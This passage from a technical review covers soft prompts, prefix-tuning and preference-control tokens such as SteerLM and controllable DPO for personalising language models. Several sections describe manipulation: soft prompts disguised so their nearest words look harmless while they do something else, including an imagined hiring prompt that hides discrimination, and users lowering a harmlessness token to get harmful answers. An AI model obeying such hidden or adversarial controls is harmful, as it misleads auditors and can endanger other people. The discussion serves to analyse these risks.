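A server usually processes many requests together in a batch. If Ana and Ben each had a fully fine-tuned model, their requests would have to go through different weights. With soft prompts they share the same weights, so the server can put each user's vectors in front of that user's request and process both in one batch. The same request can also appear several times in a batch with different prompts. Lester and colleagues used this to run five prompts for the same task at once and take a majority vote, instead of storing five copies of the 11-billion-parameter model at 42 gibibytes each.

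Li and Liang suggested training a separate prefix for each user on only that user's data. The operator could then add or delete a user by adding or deleting a prefix, and no user's data would affect anyone else's answers. They didn't test this with real users. Deleting a prefix removes everything learned from that user only if the model's weights stay frozen. If a developer trains the weights and the user vectors together, deleting a user's vectors doesn't remove what the weights have learned from that user.

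In a decoder-only model, the keys and values of soft-prompt vectors at the very front of the input don't depend on the question, so the server can compute them once and reuse them. For the ten-vector prompt in the 32-layer model, this cache has as many numbers as the prefix above and takes about 5.2 megabytes, compared with 82 kilobytes for the vectors alone. A million users would need 5.2 terabytes for caches or 82 gigabytes for vectors, so an operator might store only the vectors and cache the keys and values of users who are currently active. Caching doesn't work in T5's encoder, where the prompt's positions also attend to the question, or when a changing system prompt comes before the soft prompt.

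Even with a cache, every generated token must attend to the soft prompt's extra positions. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods that train few parameters, lists this overhead as a drawback of soft prompts. The overhead is very small when a soft prompt adds ten positions to a conversation of thousands. Li and Liang found the effect on speed negligible because the hardware processes the prefix positions in parallel.

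Access is a harder constraint, because customers can't supply their own vectors through an interface that accepts only text. Training a soft prompt requires even more access, since the gradient has to pass back through the model's weights. Soft prompts are therefore available only to people who run a model themselves and to companies that choose to support them on their own models.

### Reading the vectors

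Suppose Ben wants to see what his soft prompt holds about him. He could find the vocabulary entry whose embedding is most similar to each vector. Lester and colleagues tried this and found that the entries nearest a given vector were closely related. For one vector they were all forms of "technology", and for another they were "entirely", "completely", "totally" and similar words. When the prompt was trained on yes/no questions, roughly a fifth of them about nature or science, words such as "science" and "engineering" came up often. But the sequence of nearest words didn't read as an instruction. The task's answer words also appeared among the neighbours, especially when training had started from them, so the nearest words partly reflect the developer's choice of starting values.

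Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest words prove. They took 62 texts that had nothing to do with the task at hand. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For each one, they trained a soft prompt on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to do the task while staying close to the embeddings of the unrelated text. The loss was

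$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E\rVert^2}{L}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary task loss, $E$ holds the embeddings of the unrelated text, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly the second term pulls. They repeated every run with three random seeds, on five classification tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt held near unrelated text | Overlap of nearest words with that text |
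|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topic | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

An overlap of 94 usually means that one word differs. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, although its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion. Another graded film reviews, although its nearest words formed a line of C++ code. Keeping the prompt near a true description of the task was no better than keeping it near an irrelevant one. The average relative loss of accuracy was 1.6 percent with true descriptions and about 1.4 percent with irrelevant ones.

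Part of the explanation is that each word is the nearest one for a whole region of the embedding space, and the region contains infinitely many vectors. The many layers above can turn small differences between these vectors into very different behaviour. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens, Khashabi and colleagues couldn't bring the overlap above 60 without losing accuracy.

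Khashabi and colleagues searched for misleading prompts, so their result doesn't show that prompts from ordinary training mislead this badly. It does show that nearest words aren't reliable evidence of what a prompt does. They imagine a company selling a soft prompt that ranks job applicants. Its nearest words form a harmless description, but the prompt disadvantages a minority. Nearest words also fail in ordinary use. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), they are usually gibberish, and using them in place of the vectors loses all of the gain from training.

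Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used the model itself to describe a soft prompt in words. They ran the model on the soft prompt and copied its internal vectors at some layer. They then ran it on a text that listed several tasks with their answer options, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam, and ended with a row of placeholders. Partway through this second run, they replaced the placeholders' internal vectors with the copied ones and let the model continue writing. If the model represents the soft prompt as a task, it should continue the list with a description of that task.

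The test covered Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, open models from Meta, with 12 soft prompts per task at lengths from 7 to 56 vectors. Ramati and colleagues counted how many of the task's answer options each description included and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. The best descriptions included every option and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 on shared words. For news topics, one description read "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". Descriptions improved as the soft prompt's accuracy rose and as prompts got longer. Many others were much less clear, particularly early in training, and they left the question-type task out of the results because both accuracy and descriptions were poor.

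Some descriptions also pointed to real faults. On the five-grade reviews, the descriptions often mentioned only good, bad and neutral. With the prompts behind these descriptions, the model did confuse neighbouring grades, labelling 50.1 percent of the "terrible" reviews as "bad". In another test, Ramati and colleagues used a dataset in which certain words accidentally give away the answer, and asked the model which features the prompt relied on. When one of these words appeared in the reply, the model's predictions were more likely to lean towards the answer associated with it. The link was far too strong to be chance, but it is a correlation. They didn't test whether editing a description changed the model's behaviour.

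A stricter test is to use the description as a prompt and measure how much of the soft prompt's performance it retains. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into ordinary language. Its translations beat the methods they compared it with, but retained only 32 percent of the soft prompt's performance on average. Current methods can often name a soft prompt's task but lose most of what makes the prompt effective. User preferences are probably harder to describe. A reader can check the description of a news-sorting prompt for its four topic names, but nobody has such a list for Ben's tastes, so a plausible description of them could be wrong without anyone noticing.

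### What a prefix can do to attention

A prefix acts on the model through attention, which limits its effect in any one layer, regardless of what the prefix holds. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) works out this limit. Two content tokens are enough to illustrate the argument.

For Ben's question, "Can I take ibuprofen every day for my back?", suppose the position about to produce the answer compares its query with the keys of "day" and "back" in some layer. The exponentials of the two scores are 1 for "day" and 3 for "back". Softmax divides each by their sum, so "day" gets 25 percent of the attention and "back" gets 75 percent. The layer's output is $0.25\,v_{\text{day}}+0.75\,v_{\text{back}}$, where each $v$ is a token's value vector.

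Now add one prefix vector whose score has the exponential 4. The sum rises from 4 to 8, and the shares become 50 percent for the prefix, 12.5 percent for "day" and 37.5 percent for "back". Both content tokens have lost half their attention, but "back" still gets three times as much as "day". In general, if the prefix takes a share $\lambda$, the new output is

$$\lambda\,v_{\text{prefix}}+(1-\lambda)\big(0.25\,v_{\text{day}}+0.75\,v_{\text{back}}\big)$$

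If reflecting Ben's caution requires more attention to "day" than to "back", no prefix in this layer can produce that change. A prefix can only scale down the layer's original output and add a term of its own, which Petrov and colleagues call a bias. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so it can make the layer attend more to "day" than to "back". Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning and cannot learn tasks that require new attention patterns.

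The added term is more flexible than the word "bias" suggests, because its size depends on the query. The same prefix can change the output a lot at one position and hardly at all at another. With several prefix vectors, the query also determines how much each one contributes. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already described prefix-tuning as a gated change to the output of each attention head, one of the parallel attention calculations within a layer.

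*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also points out that the fixed ratio holds only within a layer. The prefix in layer 1 changes that layer's output at each position, and layer 2 computes its queries and keys from that output. Layer 2 may then attend more to "day" than to "back", which it wouldn't have done without the prefix. Across a deep network, a prefix can therefore rearrange attention among the content tokens, but only indirectly.

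Experiments support this. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix-tuning significantly changed the attention patterns of language models but still performed badly on recent ones. By the algebra above, the changes must have come from attention moving to the prefix or from effects on later layers. The paper attributes the poor performance to a different problem, the competition between prefix and input. If every position had the same score, ten prefix vectors would take 9 percent of the attention next to 100 tokens of text, and 0.2 percent next to 5,000. A short prefix can therefore have little influence in a long conversation, while a long prefix can take most of the attention away from a short question. Real scores are unequal, and training can raise the prefix's scores, but the same prefix has to work with both short and long inputs.

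The 2023 conclusion also looks weaker in light of the same researchers' next paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024). They proved that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and gave bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review, notes that for functions that turn one sequence into another, the required depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

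Both results can be true because a prefix doesn't need to rearrange attention among the content tokens if it can supply the answer itself. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) illustrates this with a single attention layer that has random, untrained weights. The soft prompt is built so that the layer imitates kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point by averaging the known values at nearby points, with more weight on the closer ones. The prompt works as a lookup table, and attention does the averaging. This requires a long prompt, a prompt containing very large numbers, or a wider network.

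These theorems prove that a suitable prefix exists, but not that gradient descent will find it from a few hundred examples or that it will be short enough to use. The same limits apply to the even broader theorem in *Ask, and it shall be given*, that one fixed Transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes on a GPT-2 with random weights, and they barely beat always guessing the most common answer. On the pretrained GPT-2, the same method matched or beat the alternatives. In practice, then, a trained prefix seems to depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

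Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive a limit on prompting in a different way. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns probabilities to the tasks it might face and updates them as it reads. The best prompt provides evidence that narrows these probabilities to the target task, but for some tasks no such evidence exists. Suppose a model has been trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. After a long prompt with 70 percent heads, it will predict heads with a probability of about 70 percent. But if the new task always uses one of two coins, with 30 or 70 percent heads, no sequence of flips can narrow the model's probabilities to exactly those two biases. Genewein and colleagues argue that only training the weights can overcome limits of this kind.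 Their argument applies most directly to prompts made of real tokens, since a soft prompt can contain vectors that no text would produce.

These limits may not matter much for preferences. A chat model can already write both the blunt answer that Ana wants and the careful one that Ben wants, so the soft prompt only has to select the right behaviour. The limits would matter more for a user whose preferences require a skill the model lacks.

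### Different seeds and different models

Two training runs that differ only in random seed generally end with different vectors, but on the 11-billion-parameter T5 this made little difference to performance. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task. The average score was 90.5, the best prompt for each task averaged 91.0, and a majority vote of the five reached 91.3. The largest gaps between average and best were around one point. On a test of causes and effects, for example, the average was 98.8 and the best prompt scored 100.

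The seeds mattered more on unfamiliar material. For the prompts trained on Wikipedia questions, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 on other Wikipedia questions and 2.9 on the textbook questions. Fully trained models varied even more, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 3.7, so the problem isn't specific to soft prompts. Because of this variation, a developer can't pick a reliable prompt for Ana by checking it only on the sort of question she has already rated.

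Li and Liang found that with few examples, random starting values led to low scores and high variance. Starting from the activations of real words helped considerably, even when the words were irrelevant, such as "elephant". Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better. A developer who trains one prompt per user would therefore benefit from starting every prompt from the same values, taken from real words. This would also make the prompts easier to compare. If Ana's and Ben's prompts started from different random numbers, the distance between them might reflect the random seeds more than the differences between the two users.

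Changing the model disrupts a soft prompt more than changing the seed does. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning*, Su and colleagues moved soft prompts between tasks and between models. They found that the overlap between the neurons two prompts activate was a good predictor of whether a transfer would work. This agrees with Khashabi and colleagues' finding that a prompt's position in the embedding space is a poor guide to what it does.

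Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, tried to convert old prompts for a new model without task data or training on the new model. In their best settings, 88.9 percent of the converted prompts beat the baselines. This figure doesn't measure how much of the prompts' performance survived the conversion, and the paper reports that significant headroom remained.

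A more recent paper skipped the conversion and used models that take both images and text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and loaded the same vectors into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. It tested them on 20 datasets, using mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts scored 4.0 points lower on the newer model than on the original, but they kept part of their benefit on some datasets. The paper also had the original model describe each prompt in words. The raw vectors did better than the descriptions on 18 of the 20 datasets, by 2.3 points on average.

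It is surprising that the vectors transfer at all. Two models from the same family may have similar embedding tables, which would make transfer easier, and a move to another company's model could easily fail. A model with a different embedding width can't use the vectors. The safest plan for an operator with stored user prompts is to keep the users' feedback and retrain the prompts after each change of model. The old vectors could serve as starting values, but the operator would need to test whether this saves any training.

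### Combining learned tokens

Ana wants answers that are both short and blunt. If a developer has a learned vector for each quality, the simplest approach is to put both in the input. However, each vector was trained alone, and it gets less attention when another is present. In the example with Ben's question, one prefix vector took 50 percent of the attention. Adding a second vector with the same score would leave each with a third. The two may also push the later layers in directions that don't combine well, since they weren't trained together. The special tokens of Hewitt and colleagues combined quite well anyway, but their training didn't guarantee this.

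*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) explicitly trains the combination of steering tokens. Each steering token is an input embedding for one behaviour, such as a length limit. The method trains these tokens by self-distillation, using the model's own responses as training data. It then freezes them and trains one more token, which stands for "and" and joins two of them. This token is meant to learn how to combine behaviours in general, so that it also works for pairs it has never joined.

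The paper reports that the "and" token worked for combinations it had not been trained on, even when they included behaviours that were also new to it. Steering tokens controlled the output better than written instructions did, with responses of comparable quality, and using both together worked better still. The gains were larger in larger models, where training on pairs was enough to handle combinations of more than two behaviours. If other groups confirm these results, steering tokens would remove much of the need for training examples of every combination, which was a serious difficulty for reward tokens.

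Training used only behaviours that a program can verify, which limits the method's use for user preferences. A program can check brevity but not bluntness or caution. A developer who used an AI judge for those would also be training the tokens on the judge's mistakes.

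## One token for each preference dimension, 2023 and 2024

A "good" or "bad" token records a single judgement about a response, so it can't show how users differ in what they consider good. In 2023 and 2024, several groups gave each preference dimension its own scale instead. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled responses on seven dimensions. Guo and colleagues added a training stage in which the better of two responses depends on the tokens in the input. Both methods gave users some control. But the researchers mostly measured answer quality at the best setting, and a model can write good answers without following its settings closely.

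### SteerLM

SteerLM came from the chip company NVIDIA, whose researchers wanted a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Training has four steps:

1. **Train a predictor.** Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, comes with human ratings of each response on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. A language model then learns to read a prompt and a response and write out the scores as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
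2. **Label the data.** The predictor scores the training responses, including 348,600 conversations from a dataset that had no such ratings.
3. **Fine-tune on the labels.** A fresh copy of the base model learns to write each response from the conversation so far and that response's scores.
4. **Sample, relabel and train again.** The program lists every combination of scores that occurs in the training data with quality at 9. It picks combinations at random and asks the model for responses that fit them. The predictor scores the new responses, and the model trains on them with the predicted scores in place of the requested ones.

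The relabelling in step 4 makes the labels match the predictor's scores. If the model is prompted for humour 9 and writes a joke that the predictor scores at 4, the joke becomes an example of humour 4. The list of existing combinations keeps the program from requesting scores that no training example had.

The scores sit between the user's message and the answer, and in a longer conversation a new set precedes every answer. This keeps them close to the text they are supposed to influence, whereas a marker at the start of the input gets farther away as the conversation grows. Dong and colleagues tested only single questions, so they didn't find out whether this placement helps in longer conversations.

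The main SteerLM model had 43 billion parameters. The researchers set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0, and had GPT-4 score the model's answers to 80 questions. Its total score was 104.2 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's. An open 30-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning reached 94.2 percent. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM. Their rankings imply that it would beat ChatGPT-3.5 in 59 percent of comparisons, but the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

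SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Dong and colleagues think this bias was slight, because SteerLM's lead was nearly as large with human judges. The human comparison only rules out a bias peculiar to GPT-4, since people may also favour longer answers.

Most of the improvement came from putting scores in the input. The model reached 79.7 percent of ChatGPT's total after fine-tuning on the Open Assistant conversations without scores. Adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2 percent. A later switch from human ratings to the predictor's scores added 4.6 points, probably because the predictor evens out differences between strict and lenient raters. Step 4 added only half a point.

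Dong and colleagues tested control in one setting, running 100 provocative conversation openings with the toxicity score at 0, 3, 6 and 9. The answers' average toxicity, measured with the Perspective classifier, was 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, respectively. Toxicity rose with the score, but by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than half of the increase came between scores 0 and 3.

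They tested humour with two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. On this prompt, the setting seemed to turn jokes on or off rather than vary how humorous the reply was. They suggest this could suit a chatbot that has to stay formal. However, 6 out of 9 is not a low setting, and the user had asked for a joke.

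### Dimensions on which users differ

People differ on how long and difficult they want responses to be, but hardly anyone wants lower quality. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 37,120 responses and had about 200 annotators in the United States rate them from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used these ratings to train a 70-billion-parameter model with the SteerLM method, omitting step 4 because the gains were minimal.

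Turning up verbosity raised the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, which gave users substantial control over length. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, which few readers would notice. The reading-level formula counts words, sentences and syllables, so it may miss part of the effect. In the paper's example, a low-complexity answer about gravity mentions planets and tides, and a high-complexity one mentions the curvature of spacetime. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the short answers were as accurate as the long ones, so Ana couldn't tell from this test whether choosing short answers would make them less accurate.

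They also retrained the model with one attribute missing at a time. Without complexity scores, the reading level at the usual settings fell from 8.7 to 8.0, and without verbosity scores the answers became 14 percent shorter. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, removing verbosity scores hurt the model more than removing correctness scores did. It scored 0.561 with all the attributes, 0.547 without correctness and 0.522 without verbosity. Some of this may be noise, but it is a reason to check every dimension when a user changes one.

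The group's next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), shows how much work reliable labels take. Agreement between annotators on early ratings of helpfulness was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then had at least three people rate each response, showed annotators two responses to the same prompt one after the other, and threw out about half of all the ratings. Agreement rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, but only to 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, which are among the dimensions that users would most want to set for themselves.

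Helpfulness and correctness scores also had a correlation of 0.94 in this dataset. Few responses scored high on one and low on the other, so the model has little data for learning the difference between them.

The same number can also change meaning when the dataset changes. Responses in the new dataset were about three times as long as those in the old one, and Wang and colleagues got better answers with verbosity and complexity set to 2, where the earlier paper had used 4. If Ben had saved "verbosity:4" as his preference, the developer's switch to the new dataset could have changed the length of his answers even though his setting stayed the same.

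*HelpSteer2* points out a weakness in the original method as well: nothing in the training explicitly enforces the requested scores. Its remedy, SteerLM 2.0, starts from the same Bayes' rule that explained reward tokens. The ideal probability of response $y$, given prompt $x$ and requested scores $a$, is proportional to $P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$. The original SteerLM model, $Q'$, writes ten responses to a prompt, and each one gets the weight

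$$w_i=\frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}$$

A reward model supplies $P(a\mid x,y_i)$, the probability that the response has the requested scores, and an ordinary fine-tuned model supplies $P(y_i\mid x)$. The weights, scaled to sum to one, are the target shares of the ten responses. Each response starts training with a share of 0.1. Training therefore makes a response with a target share of 0.3 more likely and one with a target share of 0.02 less likely, whereas the original method only trained the model to imitate responses.

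This should make the settings more accurate, but Wang and colleagues trained and tested it with a single combination of scores. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10, the result rose from 8.17 to 8.28 after two rounds. They didn't report how closely the model followed other settings.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted away from the fine-tuned model and reached a very large perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned very low probability to the text it generated. This version used GPT-3.5 to score responses and differed from the original in other ways, so these changes may have caused the problem.

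### Controllable preference optimisation

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage, which works like step 3 of SteerLM, used 114,000 examples, including 60,000 ordinary multi-turn conversations. The examples with tokens set one, two or all three of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in balanced proportions. For harmlessness, the group collected 3,000 harmful requests with four responses each, and GPT-4 rated every response as harmless or harmful. Harmlessness therefore has only two trained levels, labeled 1 and 5.

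The second stage uses pairs of responses. To decide which response wins, the program computes a reward that depends on the levels the user has requested:

$$R=\sum_i \omega_i s_i,\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the user has set dimension } i\\ p_i & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's score on dimension $i$ and $c_i$ is the requested level. The dimension weights $\omega_i$ sum to one, and so do the control weights $\lambda_i$. A response loses reward for missing a requested level and gains reward for high scores on dimensions with no requested level.

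Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while B scores 3 and 5. (A harmlessness score of 2 doesn't occur in the real data, but it makes the arithmetic clearer.) Each dimension has a weight of one half. When the user sets only one dimension, its control weight is 1.

| Tokens in the input | Reward of A | Reward of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.0 | B |
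| Harmlessness:2 | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0 | A |
| Harmlessness:5 | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 | B |

Training then applies the DPO loss, with the requested levels $c$ added to the input of both the model and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(x,c,y_w)-g(x,c,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

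As before, $g$ is the gain in a response's log-probability since the start of this stage. The winner $y_w$ is the response with the higher $R$ under $c$, so the same two responses can appear in the data twice, with a different winner under each token. Guo and colleagues used 120,000 pairs.

Oddly, the formula can penalize a response for being safer than requested. Under "Harmlessness:2", a response C that scores 5 on both dimensions would have a reward of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, so it would lose to A, which is equally helpful but less safe. The penalty treats the requested level as a target, but a user who chooses a low level may just be willing to accept some risk in return for a fuller answer. If the penalty applied only to scores below the requested level, A and C would tie.

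The control weight can also work against a user's request. With $\lambda=0.5$, the training value given in the paper's appendix, "Harmlessness:5" gives A a reward of 1.75 and B a reward of 1.5. A gets the higher reward even though it is less safe, whereas B got the higher reward when the user set nothing. This happens because a dimension has only $\lambda$ times as much influence when the user asks for its top level as when the user leaves it unset. The problem may not have mattered much in training, because the paper describes only harmlessness ratings for the safety data, so those pairs would have no helpfulness score to compete with harmlessness.

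The appendix also shows what the second stage contributes. These are GPT-4's scores out of 10 with each token at its lowest and highest level:

| Training | Helpfulness, level 1 to 5 | Honesty, level 1 to 5 | Harmlessness, level 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 4.48 to 6.63 | 8.02 to 8.54 | 5.1 to 6.3 |
| First stage, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 to 6.83 | 8.30 to 8.78 | 7.5 to 7.2 |
| Both stages of the method | 1.29 to 6.92 | 5.36 to 8.80 | 1.56 to 7.64 |

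Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control that the model had learned in the first stage. It favours the same response regardless of the token, so the model learns to ignore the token. A developer who adds preference tokens and then runs standard preference training could lose that control too.

Conditional training restored control and widened the range of scores, almost entirely at the low end. At level 5, helpfulness was 6.92, compared with 6.83 after ordinary DPO. The steps between levels were also uneven. Helpfulness scores from level 1 to level 5 were 1.29, 2.12, 5.33, 6.87 and 6.92, so moving from level 4 to level 5 changed almost nothing. Honesty was lower at level 3 than at level 2.

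The helpfulness token may also control length and style. Guo and colleagues asked for the opening paragraph of a story about a time traveller. The model wrote four sentences at helpfulness level 3 and thirteen much more ornate ones at level 5. If that is typical, Ana can't ask for the most helpful answer without getting a long one.

### The Mistral-7B results

In the main comparison, Guo and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench and honesty with HaluEval 2.0, which tests for made-up facts. They measured harmlessness with 200 attack prompts from a competition to manipulate language models. GPT-4 scored the answers, and human annotators gave similar scores on a sample. The strongest baseline trained on the same data was Curry-DPO, a version of DPO that trains on the objectives in separate rounds.

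| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness:5 on every test | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty:5 on every test | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness:5 on every test | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| The matching token on each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |
| Ordinary DPO, no token | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO, no token | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |

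The paper's headline figure is 7.69, a full point above Curry-DPO. The researchers got it by picking the best-scoring token for each test. With one token used throughout, the average is between 5.92 and 6.71, so the best single token only ties with Curry-DPO, which uses no preference token.

Choosing the wrong token lowers scores sharply. "Harmlessness:5" raises harmlessness to 7.30 but leaves helpfulness at 4.09, below even the 6.53 of the model that had only ordinary fine-tuning. "Helpfulness:5" does the reverse and leaves harmlessness at 3.37, well below ordinary DPO. To get 7.69 in practice, an operator would need a system that recognises attacks and switches tokens before the model answers, since an attacker won't switch them. The paper doesn't test such a system, and one that could recognise attacks reliably might simply refuse them.

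The matching token beat the baselines on each test, which is useful to someone who knows what they want. But its lead over Curry-DPO on helpfulness is 0.21 points. The main table reports a score of 7.11 for this token and the appendix reports 6.92 on the same benchmark, so differences of this size may not mean much.

A fairer test of the method would set all three tokens to 5 and run all three benchmarks. The training data included such combinations, but neither the main table nor the appendix reports a benchmark run with more than one token. The evidence on combinations comes from a case study and, it seems, from a figure on how the weights affect control of helpfulness and honesty. The tables also omit results for the finished model without tokens, which is how most people would use it.

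### Dimensions left unset

The case study suggests that a model may neglect dimensions the user doesn't mention. Guo and colleagues asked the model how to hide money from the police. With "Helpfulness:5" and "Honesty:5", it confidently listed methods. When they added "Harmlessness:5", it discouraged the idea and suggested lawful ways to manage wealth. This is one example, but the low harmlessness score under "Helpfulness:5" also supports this.

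This shouldn't happen under the reward formula, because training is supposed to push every unset dimension as high as possible. A likely cause is the training data. The paper notes that the pairs with helpfulness and honesty scores came from a dataset without safety material. If those responses had no harmlessness score, the harmlessness term had nothing to maximise, and the model learned from them to be helpful without learning to be careful.

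An operator can avoid unset tokens by always supplying a level for every trained dimension. In SteerLM, the string always lists every attribute, and the developer fills in defaults. *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models* (2024) likewise puts both a helpfulness level and a harmlessness level in its control tokens. The method trains the model on its own responses, scored by reward models. Operators still can't directly set qualities that have no token. Neither method has one for caution about medicines, so Ben would have to hope that some other setting also makes the model more cautious about them.

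The strength of the control can also cause problems, and users can't adjust it. As Guo and colleagues raised the control weight $\lambda$, the model followed the tokens more closely, while the quality of its answers first improved and then declined. They found the best balance at about 0.4 and suggest that excessive control impairs the model's ability to write. A plausible reason is that a large $\lambda$ in the formula makes hitting the requested level outweigh everything else, so training increasingly favours responses that match the token but are otherwise poor.

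### Who may set a safety token

Korbak and colleagues trained on unwanted text marked with a "bad" token, but the developer always supplied the "good" token when the model generated text. With preference tokens, the user can make that choice. A user who can set the harmlessness token can get a more harmful model than one trained without tokens. In the appendix to the Mistral-7B experiments, the finished model scored 1.56 for harmlessness under the lowest harmlessness token, compared with 2.60 for the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

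Dong and colleagues mention legitimate uses in game characters and in red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its faults. Because malicious users might exploit the same feature, the group suggests that users could control only some attributes unless they show an acceptable reason to control more. In general, though, it prefers giving developers explicit control over a model's values to imposing fixed ones. Guo and colleagues warn that adversarial users could steer the model towards harmful content, and advise developers to think carefully before giving full access. Neither group tested a restriction.

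NVIDIA listed toxicity among the attributes that users could specify for an earlier SteerLM model, but for the 70-billion-parameter model it advertised control of creativity, complexity and verbosity. The second description is consistent with giving users only some of the attributes, but users can still set the others, because the larger model's training included toxicity scores and anyone who downloads the weights can write whatever scores they like.

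A company that runs the model on its own servers can do more, because it assembles the input. In SteerLM's format, the scores come after the user's message, so the company's software can fill them in. Guo and colleagues put their tokens in the same text as the user's request, so the company would have to find and remove any that users typed. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial prompts can weaken a setting, so preventing users from changing a token doesn't guarantee its effect.

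Dividing harmlessness into smaller parts would also help. GPT-4's scoring instructions for the Mistral-7B experiments cover physical, psychological and social harm, along with damage to property, the environment and institutions. Ben may reasonably want frank information about a risk that only he would bear, but he has a much weaker claim to help with something that would hurt other people. Setting a single harmlessness token low makes the model less cautious about both. If caution about the user's own risks had a separate token, an operator could let Ben set that one and keep the others fixed.

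Fixing "Harmlessness:5" for everyone would be simpler, but in the Mistral-7B tests that setting reduced the helpfulness score by almost half. Adding "Helpfulness:5" might recover much of that loss, as the lawful financial advice in the case study suggests. Mistral-7B is also small by current standards, and a larger model might lose less. An operator would have to measure the loss on its own model, with the combination of tokens it plans to use.

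## Setting trade-offs between dimensions, 2024 to 2026

A level such as "Verbosity:1" specifies how much of a quality the user wants, even if no good answer has that much of it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness at 10 and verbosity at 1. There may be no text that fits both levels, in which case the user can't predict what the model will write. From 2024 onwards, several groups tried letting users choose how much each dimension matters to them instead, with the system looking for the best response under that balance.

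### Trade-off weights and the Pareto front

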